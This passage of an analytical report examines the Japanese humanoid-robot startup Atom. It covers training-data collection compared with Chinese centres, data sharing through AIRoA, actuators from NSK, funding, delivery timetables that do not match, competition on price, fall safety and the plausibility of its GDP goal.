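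China began building such centres earlier, and its largest are much bigger than Japan's. *China's first heterogenous humanoid robot training facility set to put into use* (Global Times, 2025) described one in Shanghai in April 2025. The state-backed National and Local Co-Built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center was preparing to train many types of humanoid there and share the data on a large scale with the whole industry. Global Times is state-run and published the article before the facility opened, so it is evidence only of the aim.

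Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* describes a centre about seven times the size of the one in Narashino. Operators use VR equipment and motion capture to teach 1.66-metre-tall Kuavo humanoids to return empty boxes, sort materials, and weigh and package goods. The city government reports more than 20 basic skills, a success rate above 95% and over 6 million data points a year.

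RealMan, a Beijing robot company, has a centre with 108 robots in 3,000 square metres. Wiley Industry News (2025) reports that it produces over a million data points a year, from settings such as elderly care and car production.

Neither centre's figure is in hours, and "data point" has no fixed meaning. It could be a single camera image or a whole demonstration. The table shows how much the choice of definition matters.

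| If one data point is | Beijing centre, hours a year | RealMan, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One image, at 30 a second | 56 | 9 |
| A 20-second demonstration | 33,000 | 5,600 |
| A one-minute demonstration | 100,000 | 17,000 |

A "data point" more likely means a whole demonstration, since a company is unlikely to advertise an hour of video a week. But RealMan's output then looks low for its 108 robots. Even at one minute per data point, each robot would record for only about 37 minutes per working day. The robots may spend most of their time on other work, or RealMan may discard most of what they record. Either way, the number of robots is a poor guide to the amount of data, including for the 35 robots in Narashino and the 200 that Atom wants.

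If both centres count 20-second demonstrations, the Beijing centre produces about half as much data a year as Atom plans to average between its two milestones. Atom's plan would then be large even by Chinese standards. However, some Chinese companies have already collected more. The Maniformer team has collected 200,000 hours, a third more than Atom's target for 2029, though it may count hours less strictly than Atom, which counts only valid ones.

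Japan is behind in the quantity of recordings. Its two largest planned collections, Atom's and MW's, will not reach 150,000 hours until 2029, while Generalist AI already had 270,000 in November 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with what Isobe, the head of INSOL-HIGH, told News On Japan, which was that there was "still virtually no gap with the rest of the world" and that Japan was good at accumulating data at home. Japan may well be close to other countries in knowing how to put robots into factories.

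People in the field have doubts about how well the Chinese data will carry over to real work. According to Wiley Industry News, RealMan's centre is meant to address data that does not generalise, gaps between simulation and reality, and the lack of standard formats. Eric Zheng, who runs the centre, says robots also need to become easier to use and cheaper. Humanoid Guide's *Inside China's largest humanoid robot training centre* reports experts' concern that controlled demonstrations differ sharply from the varied, uncertain conditions of real places.

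The objection applies to the Beijing success rate of over 95%, because a robot that practises returning the same boxes to the same shelf can reach that level and still fail in a warehouse with different boxes. The city government does not explain how much the tests varied. Atom intends to report separate success rates for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and the Chinese centres' results would be much more useful if they did the same.

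### AIRoA's role in sharing

AIRoA, which plans to release an open dataset, is the main way for Japanese companies to share robot data. At the September panel, Okuya, an economy ministry official, said the government was gathering usable robot recordings and first-person data at AIRoA as far as possible. AIRoA's Matsushima said that retail companies might jointly create data under nearly real conditions and train a fairly general model, which each company would then adapt to its own shops.

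Okuya used welding as an example. A shipbuilder can never release data on how it welds submarines. But a model has to learn ordinary welding first, and many companies could contribute recordings of that without revealing secrets. The shipbuilder would then train the shared model further on its private data. Okuya said companies had become noticeably more willing to discuss such arrangements in the past two years.

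This division would suit Atom, whose single building in Toyosu offers limited variety. If a dozen companies each contribute data on basic movements from their own sites, the shared dataset will cover far more rooms and objects than Atom could set up alone. Atom could train on that dataset first and use its own robots to collect data on finger movements, force and balance.

Companies can combine their data easily only if they store it in the same way. One company might record joint angles in degrees and another in radians, or one might list the left arm first and another the right. A model trained on both datasets without conversion would learn the wrong movements. A common format specifies the units, joint order, timestamps and camera names, so engineers do not have to write a new conversion for every dataset. It does not remove physical differences between robots, such as three-fingered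 and five-fingered hands, so models still have to learn those.

The government programme gives AIRoA some influence over this. Of the 13 projects in NEDO's *ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧*, three include a promise to contribute to AIRoA:

- MW will hand over its dataset, its trained models and what it learns about running its computers.
- SB Intuitions will publish data from its mock production lines free of charge in a format that follows AIRoA's. It will remove sensitive material first, and will pass on lessons from real lines only to AIRoA and similar bodies.
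- The robot maker ugo will contribute data and results from its work on assembly, for which it plans to record about 300,000 episodes, including touch.

The ugo data could be particularly useful to Atom because it covers assembly and touch, which Atom finds hardest to get data for. But ugo also plans to sell assembly data, and it has not said which recordings it will give AIRoA and which it will charge for. NEDO's summaries of Atom's plan do not mention AIRoA or its format.

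### Closed, pooled and public data

A company that keeps its data closed can choose every task to suit its robot and stop competitors from using the data. But it has to pay for all of its data collection, including recordings of simple gripping that ten other companies are also making, and outsiders cannot check the quality of the data.

A pool such as J-HRTI's spreads the cost among its members and still gives them an advantage over non-members. Its weakness is that each member would rather receive good data than contribute it. Tsumura has good reason to share how a robot lifts a carton, but much less reason to share a process that sets its medicines apart. J-HRTI expects members to contribute workplace data and know-how as they start using robots, but the data also becomes commercially valuable then, so members may share less.

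Public data helps the most people and lets them check it, but its collectors have trouble recovering their costs. Companies therefore tend to publish data when the state pays part of the cost or when publication helps to sell something else. For example, eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* (2026) reports that Noitom Robotics, a motion-capture company, gave away 617.5 hours of precise recordings of 132 people. About 372 hours show whole-body movement, and 246 show people handling 40 different objects.

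Atom could use these recordings to help train its balance controller, because they show how people shift their weight when they crouch, turn or carry something. Like other recordings of people, they contain no motor commands. Public robot data that includes touch is much scarcer. Hou and colleagues' dataset has only about 40 hours of demonstrations with touch.

### What Atom will publish and what it can keep

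Atom plans to keep most of the project closed but make some parts public. According to NEDO's summary, the company will publish its VLA model and code, part of its data on five-fingered hands, and its benchmark. It will also report the results of its workplace trials and what it has learned about collecting data and running the training system. Part of the collection site will be open to outsiders. The summary gives no dates for these steps.

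The word "part" lets Atom choose almost freely how much of the data to publish, and which kinds. XNOVA has promised up to 1,000 of its planned 3,000 hours. The same share of Atom's target would be 50,000 hours. Even 1% of the target, or 1,500 hours, would be valuable. That is 270,000 demonstrations of 20 seconds each, more than 20 times the number with touch in Hou and colleagues' dataset. This assumes that Atom includes the touch and force readings, which are the rarest part of the data, and doesn't publish only images and joint angles.

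Several other things are missing from the list, so Atom can keep them private:

- most of the Foundry's recordings
- the data it gathers at customers' workplaces
- the world model
- the software that controls balance and the whole body
- the design of the robot

The missing control software limits what others can do with the published VLA. A company with a different humanoid would have to connect the model to its own controller and probably collect new data to adapt it. Researchers could still study how the model uses force and build on it instead of training a model from scratch.

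Atom also intends to charge for using the VLA from fiscal 2030, although it promises to publish the model. It could do both by releasing an early version and selling a better one, or by allowing research but not commercial use under the licence. Atom has not announced the terms. An early version with a restrictive licence would be far less useful to other Japanese robot makers than the current model with a permissive one.

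Publishing the benchmark is the easiest step for Atom and could help outsiders the most, if it includes the exact parts, starting positions and scoring rules. Videos and a list of task names would not be enough.

Opening the site could mean anything from guided tours to letting another company use the robots for a month. Atom would benefit most from inviting manufacturers to bring their own parts, bins and trays to Toyosu and having operators record data with them. The manufacturers would find out whether a humanoid could do their work, as they can at FastLabel's centre, and Atom would get some of the variety that its own building lacks. But a manufacturer might agree only if the recordings of its parts stayed private. Those recordings would then improve Atom's model without adding to the data Atom can publish.

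## Building the robot in Japan, and the aim of a core industry

Atom wants to build its robot in Japan, deliver thousands of them and help turn humanoids into an industry the country depends on. Besides good recordings from Toyosu, the company needs durable joints, money to build robots before customers pay for them, and a reason for customers to choose its robot over a cheaper one from abroad.

### The joints and hands

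Atom plans to give the ATOM HUMANOID two arms, two legs, five-fingered hands and force sensors. According to Beyond Next Ventures, Atom does the planning, design and integration itself and works with outside suppliers on the parts. Neither Atom's autumn releases nor NEDO's summary includes the robot's height, weight, number of joints or maximum load, so the calculations below use an assumed weight of 60 kilograms and height of 1.6 metres.

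Every powered joint needs an actuator, a unit that usually combines a motor, bearings and a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for turning force. The joints need very different amounts of force. A wrist that holds a 1-kilogram part 10 centimetres away has to produce about 1 newton-metre (N·m) of torque. If the robot stands on one bent leg with its weight 15 centimetres behind the knee, the knee has to produce almost 90 times as much:

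*60 kg × 9.8 × 0.15 m ≈ 88 N·m*

A motor that produces 2 N·m can manage this with a 50:1 reducer, which raises the torque to 100 N·m before friction. The joint then turns at a fiftieth of the motor's speed, and it also becomes hard to push from outside, because the motor's inertia counts for more:

*inertia felt at the joint = ratio² × inertia of the motor*

The factor is 2,500 at 50:1 but only 100 at 10:1. A leg with low-ratio gears can therefore give way smoothly when a foot lands too early, while one with high-ratio gears passes more of the shock to the gear teeth and bearings. However, a low ratio requires a stronger motor, which is usually heavier.

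A humanoid therefore needs a range of actuators. On 26 November 2026, NSK, the bearing maker and Atom's partner, announced small and large sizes to join the medium ones it had presented a year earlier. NSK has both rotary actuators, which turn a joint directly, and linear ones, which push and pull much as a muscle does.

| Type | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Wrist, elbow | Knee, shoulder | Waist, hip |
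| Linear | Forearm | Upper arm, leg | Thigh |

NSK also introduced an actuator with low-ratio gears, mainly for wrists, elbows and the legs of four-legged robots.

Hands are harder to build because the motors, cables and sensors have to fit into a small space. Every half-kilogram in a hand 60 centimetres from the shoulder adds about 3 N·m to the load on the shoulder when the arm is stretched out, so Atom's choice of five fingers affects the size of the arm's motors and the battery as well as the hand.

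More joints also make a robot less reliable. If a humanoid has 40 actuators and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 33%. For a machine with ten joints, the most that Muso Action allows in its warehouse arm, the chance is 10%. Getting the humanoid's figure below 4% would require an annual failure rate of about 0.1% per actuator. The legs get especially heavy use, since a robot that takes one step a second for two hours a day takes 1.8 million steps in 250 working days.

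Actuators can also be a large part of the cost. Yokoyama says Atom intends to start production at 12 million yen per robot. If each of the 40 actuators cost 100,000 yen, together they would cost 4 million yen, a third of that figure. Large orders should bring the price down. At 40 per robot, 200 robots need 8,000 actuators and 10,000 robots need 400,000, which is enough to justify a dedicated production line.

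Companies that use humanoids already need help with breakdowns. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that GMO, which lends out robots from its lab in Shibuya, has equipped a van as a "humanoid ambulance" that brings an engineer to the customer. A Japanese maker has an advantage if it can deliver a spare knee the next day, but a service company like GMO can reduce that advantage by looking after foreign robots.

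### What NSK has agreed to

On 26 August, Atom and NSK announced a memorandum of understanding on a strategic partnership. Atom confirmed it in its September release, which includes no order, price or delivery date. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together, so it is weaker evidence than a supply contract. NSK's November announcement does not name Atom as a customer for the new actuators.

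The partnership still makes technical sense. Sun Media, a Taiwanese news agency, describes NSK as the world's third-largest bearing maker and the leader in ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion. It also describes NSK as one of the few companies that can make most of the parts in a humanoid's joint. A supplier that controls the material, heat treatment, grinding and inspection can trace a failed joint to its cause more easily than a robot maker that buys parts from five companies.

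NSK's new actuators may not be on the market in time for Atom's first 200 robots, which Atom wants to deliver in 2027. NSK will provide samples after a trade show in early December 2026 and wants the actuators on the market by fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. Atom could build the robots with samples, with NSK's medium actuators or with other companies' parts, but changing actuators later would alter how the robot moves. Engineers would then have to retune the balance controller and check how well the older recordings from Toyosu still fit.

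NSK is also pursuing robotics work outside Atom. It bought shares in RT Corporation, which develops humanoids and other robots that work with people, and now holds more than a third of the votes, according to NSK's *Strategic Investment in AI Robotic Company, RT Corporation* (2025). In May, NSK (2026) signed a separate memorandum on robotics with Taiwan's Delta Electronics and set up a robotics department. It is also a contractor in SB Intuitions' project. NSK can therefore profit from humanoids even if Atom fails, but Atom would have trouble replacing a partner with NSK's range.

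Other parts makers are trying to build complete robots. Kyodo News' *Japan industry, academia team up to build hulking rescue robots* (2025) reports that the electronics maker Murata, Waseda University and two other companies planned a three-metre, 300-kilogram rescue robot made entirely from Japanese components. KyoHA (2025), a Kyoto alliance for Japanese humanoids, said that Japan had no organised system for developing humanoid hardware, and it planned to use general-purpose parts in its own first prototype. Japan is strong in components, but Atom still has to do much of the work of building a humanoid supply chain from them.

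### The money

Atom has announced three kinds of funding.

| Source | Announced | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | May 2026 | 3 billion yen | Investment |
| GENIAC | September 2026 | Not stated by Atom or NEDO | Subsidy |
| Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation | November 2026 | Up to 2 billion yen | Credit line |
| Mizuho Bank | November 2026 | Up to 1.5 billion yen | Credit line |
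| MUFG Bank | November 2026 | Up to 1 billion yen | Credit line |

The venture firms ANRI, Beyond Next Ventures and JAFCO led the seed round. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, lists the other investors as including the government-backed JIC Venture Growth Investments and funds linked to all three banks that later provided credit. The banks' groups therefore share in the gains if Atom succeeds, which may make them more patient than ordinary lenders.

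Atom may borrow up to 4.5 billion yen from the banks, according to its November release, but it has not disclosed how much it has drawn. Mizuho's share replaces an August loan agreement for the same amount, so the two should not be added together. Atom wants to spend the money on its own cluster of graphics processors for training models and on starting mass production.

The subsidy shows a change in policy. An earlier GENIAC call for robot models, which closed in March 2026, excluded "multi-purpose robots", which covered humanoids, wheeled robots with arms and service robots. The government included them in a new call on 18 May. According to Atom, this was the programme's first opportunity for companies developing humanoids. The subsidy will help pay for the computing power to train Atom's model, but neither Atom's release nor NEDO's list of the 13 selected projects gives the amount.

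Without the subsidy, Atom has access to at most 7.5 billion yen, which looks like enough for the Foundry. At 4 million yen a year each, the 96 operators estimated earlier would cost about 800 million yen over 25 months, and 200 robots at 12 million yen each would cost 2.4 billion. The remaining 4.3 billion would have to cover the engineers, the computers, the building and preparing a factory.

The money Atom has secured is far too little for production on the scale it wants. At 12 million yen each, 10,000 robots a year would bring in 120 billion yen. If Atom had to pay for parts and assembly three months before customers paid for the robots, and its costs were close to the price, it would need about 30 billion yen to cover the gap. Aoki told Yokoyama that carrying the business through to the end could take 100 or 200 billion yen. Atom has secured between 4% and 8% of that, mostly as loans.

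### Two timetables that do not match

In its November release, Atom aims to deliver 200 robots in 2027 and 10,000 in 2030. That is a fifty-fold increase in three years, or growth by a factor of about 3.7 every year:

*(10,000 / 200)^(1/3) ≈ 3.7*

At a steady rate, deliveries would look like this:

| Year | Robots delivered | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 | 200 |
| 2028 | 740 | 940 |
| 2029 | 2,700 | 3,650 |
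| 2030 | 10,000 | 13,650 |

The plan NEDO published is much slower. Its milestones are a cumulative 200 robots by September 2029, robot sales from fiscal 2030 (which begins in April 2030), and mass production and expansion into other industries from fiscal 2031. On the steady path above, Atom would have delivered about 3,000 robots by September 2029, 15 times the number in NEDO's summary.

Neither document explains why the two figures differ. NEDO's figure may cover only the robots in the subsidised project, while the November figure also includes machines that Atom lends, leases or supplies for trials. This could account for the 200 robots in 2027, but it is a less convincing explanation for the following years, because Atom would have to place about 3,650 robots with customers before it started selling any. At 12 million yen each, those robots would be worth 44 billion yen, almost ten times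 the credit lines. Atom may also have sped up its plans since it applied for the subsidy, but its November release does not mention a change.

NEDO's timetable is more plausible than Atom's. The robot was still under development in October 2026, and Atom expects to have only 30 by August 2027. If those 30 count towards the 200, Atom must deliver the other 170 in the last four months of the year, or more than 40 a month. To reach 10,000 in 2030, it would have to finish 40 robots every working day. Atom will need manufacturing partners for that, and it did not name any in the November release.

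Other companies test for a long time between the first deliveries and volume production. The British company Humanoid will use its first installations at the German parts maker Schaeffler, in 2026 and 2027, to check performance, availability, reliability and ease of repair. Only then will it offer its robots more widely. Atom also says it will expand deliveries in stages while it checks safety and quality at customers' sites. If those checks uncover a weak knee or a hand that wears out, growing 3.7-fold a year would put the same fault into thousands of robots.

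### Why a customer might want a Japanese humanoid

Japan's labour shortage is the strongest part of Atom's argument. Muso Action estimates that picking goods and feeding them into sorting machines make up about half of all warehouse work, and that people still do most of it because the products are so varied. Warehouses will pay for any machine that can take over this work, so the shortage supports the case for automation in general more than the case for giving a robot legs or five-fingered hands, or for building it in Japan.

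Atom says a humanoid fits into a site laid out for people and can move to another bench if the order changes. These advantages matter most in older factories with narrow walkways and small production runs. A large new warehouse can install conveyors and simpler robots from the start, and may find them cheaper.

Economic security is the argument specifically for a Japanese maker. Atom warns in its project summary of economic and security risks if foreign humanoids flow into the country. A factory robot carries cameras through the production area and receives software updates from its maker, so a customer has to trust that company with its secrets and with control of the machine. For some sites, a Japanese maker is close to a requirement. FastLabel, which is developing an inspection robot for power stations, says there is strong demand for both hardware and software to be Japanese.

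However, many Japanese companies have already accepted foreign robots. The members of J-HRTI train Chinese-made humanoids in Narashino, and GMO's lab opened with only Chinese models. KDDI wants to choose its shop robots with economic security in mind, but its plan includes an American two-legged robot and a Korean wheeled one alongside Japanese models. Telexistence lists the lack of a mass-produced Japanese humanoid as one of three barriers to using robots in shops and warehouses. Customers who would prefer a domestic robot have had to buy abroad, and Atom has to reach the market before they build their operations around another company's robot.

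There will also be limits to how much of the robot can be made in Japan. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has arranged for Korean companies to supply the parts for its Atlas humanoid, except Nvidia's chips, according to Newsway, a Korean news site. Atom may well end up similarly combining Japanese joints with a foreign processor. This would still reduce its dependence on any one country, but an export ban on chips could stop production just as a shortage of joints could.

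### Competing on price

Unitree, one of China's largest humanoid makers, put its small G1 on sale in 2024 from about $16,000, or 2.4 million yen at 150 yen to the dollar, a fifth of Atom's 12 million yen. The two machines are not equivalent, because the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall and its basic version lacks the hands for assembly work. But given the price difference, a Japanese robot may have to be much better to compete.

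How much better depends on the cost of each completed task. Suppose a robot lasts five years, works 4,000 hours a year and costs 10% of its price a year to maintain. Suppose a worker costs 2,000 yen an hour, each attempt takes one minute and each failure takes a person three minutes to fix, as in the earlier example.

| Price of the robot | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million yen | 90% | 33 yen |
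| 12 million yen | 75% | 68 yen |
| 2.4 million yen | 90% | 15 yen |
| 2.4 million yen | 75% | 40 yen |

A person who completes 60 tasks an hour also costs 33 yen per task, so if Atom's robot reached its 2029 target of 90% success in familiar conditions, it would only break even with a worker. It would still cost less to use than a robot that sold for a fifth of the price but succeeded only 75% of the time, because fixing the extra failures would cost more than the lower price saved.

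This helps Atom only if it keeps a lead in reliability. J-HRTI is training Chinese robots on Japanese workplace data, and if one of them reaches 90%, it will do the same job for less than half the cost. Atom's model and data are therefore worth more to it than building the body. Atom could earn money by adapting its model to other companies' robots, although it currently plans to develop its model and robot together.

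Mass production should narrow the price gap. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time total output doubles. If Atom's costs fall by 15% per doubling, growing from 200 robots to 13,650 would bring the price down from 12 million yen to about 4.5 million. If four Japanese makers split that output equally, each maker's output would double two fewer times, and the price would fall only to about 6.2 million. Atom, Telexistence and Highlanders are all developing their own humanoids with support from the same programme. Supporting several designs makes sense while nobody knows which will work, but supporting them all for too long would keep each maker's costs high.

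### Rivals with more money and larger plans

Atom's target of 200 robots in 2027 is small beside what several other companies have planned.

The German company Agile Robots intends to make 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids that year with Nvidia's support, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Agile Robots prévoit jusqu'à 2 000 humanoïdes de recherche* (2026). It will sell them to universities and company laboratories, which tolerate faults that factories would not. Boston Dynamics is a more direct competitor. Hyundai aims to mass-produce Atlas in 2028 with parts from companies including Hyundai Mobis and Samsung SDI. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics appointed Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, as chief executive in October to lead its move to large-scale manufacturing.

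Hyundai can also put the robots to work in its own car factories. This gives Boston Dynamics a first customer, real production lines to collect data on and a reason to keep going through a bad year. Atom can collect data at its Toyosu site, but it has no car factories and has to find outside customers for its robots. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in Korea as part of the companies' alliance. That is about 120 times the funding Atom can draw on, though it is not all for robots. LG is entering the field as well and plans to unveil a two-legged robot with Nvidia in early 2027, according to eWeek's *LG and Nvidia Are Building a Humanoid Robot for 2027* (2026).

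China already has humanoids in large numbers. More than 2,000 took part in a competition in Beijing in August 2026, according to a headline that accompanied Sun Media's article on NSK. That is ten times as many as Atom wants to deliver in all of 2027. Investors have noticed that a robot that can race is not necessarily useful. Another headline on the same page reported that Unitree's shares lost half their value within a month of their listing. A fall in share prices could make it harder for every humanoid company to raise money, especially Atom, which needs far more than it has.

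Atom may also face a much larger rival in Japan. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reported in August that Mitsubishi would start mass-producing humanoids in 2027 and planned to make 1,000 a month. At that rate it would make 12,000 a year, more than Atom's target for 2030. If Mitsubishi succeeds, Atom could be only a small part of Japan's humanoid industry. It would have to compete with a group that can finance its own factories, but it could also benefit from the suppliers that Mitsubishi's large orders would attract.

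Besides the 13 robot projects, the government, through NEDO, has selected the company Noetra and the research institute AIST to develop a foundation model for robots and physical AI. If they make it available to Japanese companies, Atom could start its training from that model and concentrate on its robot's hands and legs. But its competitors could do the same, so they would no longer need to match Atom's general training to compete with it.

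### Legs or wheels

Most of the tasks Atom plans for logistics, its first market, take place on flat floors. Workers there already push carts and drive forklifts, so a robot with arms on a wheeled base could reach many of the same shelves. It would need fewer joints and less balance data, and its operators could record tasks without also controlling two legs.

American companies are developing this alternative. Bear Robotics, which has more than 16,000 service robots in commercial use, agreed in June to buy Kinisi Robotics, the maker of a wheeled humanoid called KR1 (Bear Robotics, 2026). Bear wants to add picking and sorting to a fleet that already delivers and cleans. Bear already has the customers, maintenance staff and operating data that Atom still has to acquire. Kinisi also brings a cheap glove that records people's hand movements, so it can collect data without waiting for robots.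 Bear's fleet shows that a company can deploy many wheeled robots before solving the harder problems of handling objects. It does not prove that the KR1 can do Atom's jobs, because delivering plates is much easier than assembling parts.

Simpler machines also use less power, but the savings are small. Over 4,000 hours, Muso Action's 400-watt arm uses 4,400 kilowatt-hours less than a 1,500-watt humanoid. At 25 yen per kilowatt-hour, that saves about 110,000 yen, less than 1% of the price of a 12-million-yen robot.

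The battery matters much more. An eight-hour shift at 1,500 watts takes 12 kilowatt-hours. A battery storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 60 kilograms, as much as the robot in the example. A 10-kilogram battery would last 80 minutes, so staff or an automatic station would have to change it about every hour and a quarter. Muso's arm avoids the problem by running on mains power. Atom's robot could draw much less than 1,500 watts, especially when it stands still, but without a published figure, a customer cannot know how many batteries or spare robots a shift would need.

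Legs are worth their cost where a robot has to climb steps, cross a raised threshold or stand in a gap too narrow for a stable wheeled base. Such places are more common in old factories than in modern warehouses. Atom plans to start in logistics and move to manufacturing later, so it will begin in the market where legs help less, though handling mistakes also do less harm there. A wheeled version could use the same arms and hands and much of the same data. Atom could sell it while still developing the legs, but its published plans do not include one.

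### Robots that can fall

When a factory worker presses the emergency stop on a fixed robot arm, the power goes off and brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it can make a robot that was standing still fall over. If the power stays on, the robot keeps moving after someone has told it to stop.

A fall can do serious harm. If a robot 1.6 metres tall tips over stiffly like a pole, the speed of its head at the floor is

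*√(3 × 9.8 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9 metres a second,*

or about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would usually bend its knees or put out a hand, which lowers the speed but makes it harder to predict where it will land. It may also be carrying a box.

Designers can have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this takes time and fails if the fault is in the leg. They can also fence the robot in, but few warehouse aisles have the space. A clear circle with a radius of 2.3 metres, enough for the robot's height plus a margin, covers about 17 square metres. The customer would also lose much of the benefit of using a humanoid, which is that the site doesn't have to be rebuilt around it.

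Traditional safety rules for industrial robots are based on machines that stay put when they stop. ISO, the international standards organisation, has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Companies need agreed answers to questions such as how close people may stand, what counts as a safe stop and how a maker proves that its robot complies. Until those answers exist, each customer has to judge the risk for itself, and insurers and safety managers have reason to be strict.

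Atom says it will check the safety that customers require as it expands deliveries, but its September and November releases do not name a standard it intends to meet. It could start by deploying robots in areas without people, or at night. MW does this with its household robot, which works when nobody is in the room. This approach would let Atom run useful trials without waiting for new rules, but it would shrink the market because many of the jobs Atom describes involve working alongside people. A two-year delay in settling the rules would affect Atom's 2030 target more than a moderate shortage of training data.

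### How large is 1% of GDP?

Atom says it aims to raise Japan's gross domestic product (GDP) by 1%, but it gives no date for this in its releases. Japan's GDP is more than 600 trillion yen a year, so 1% is more than 6 trillion yen.

Deliveries of 10,000 robots at 12 million yen each would bring in 120 billion yen, a fiftieth of the 6 trillion yen. To reach 6 trillion at that price, Atom would have to sell 500,000 robots a year, even if every part came from Japan. GDP counts only the value added within the country, so if imported parts made up 30% of the price, the number would rise to about 710,000. If the price fell to 4.5 million yen, Atom would need to sell about 1.3 million a year, even with no imported parts.

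Robots also add to GDP through the work they do. If each did work worth 4 million yen a year that would otherwise not get done, 1.5 million working robots would add 6 trillion yen. This is a more plausible route than sales alone, because the number of working robots can build up over several years of deliveries. But the 13,650 robots that Atom would have delivered by the end of 2030 would add only about 55 billion yen, or 0.01% of GDP. The contribution would be smaller if robots replaced workers who then could not find equally productive work, though a labour shortage makes that less likely.

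Aoki's export estimate is on the same scale as the GDP goal. He told Yokoyama that the business might produce a trade surplus of 5 trillion yen a year, enough to justify spending 100 or 200 billion yen. At 12 million yen per robot, that means exporting more than 400,000 robots a year. Foreign customers have no national security reason to prefer a Japanese robot, and American or Korean customers may have a security reason to avoid one. Atom would have to win these sales on price and performance against the companies that are now ahead of it.

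Atom's partners and potential customers are planning for a much smaller market. KDDI plans for 1,000 robots in 2030, 10,000 in 2035 and 100,000 in 2040, a tenfold increase every five years, while Atom's deliveries would grow fifty-fold in three. NSK aims for 100 billion yen of annual sales from its whole robotics business in fiscal 2036. If it earned 1.2 million yen from each humanoid, a tenth of Atom's starting price, it would reach that target with about 83,000 robots across all its customers. NSK would presumably have set a higher target if it expected Atom alone to sell half a million.

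On these figures, Atom's 1% goal would probably take decades to reach, and 10,000 robots a year would make a good-sized company but not a core industry. Japan's parts makers have a better chance of growing large soon, because they can sell to every humanoid maker that governments allow them to supply. NSK's joints would add to Japan's GDP even if they went into a German or American robot. Japan could therefore gain an important humanoid-parts industry, with Atom as one of its customers, even if most finished robots came from elsewhere.
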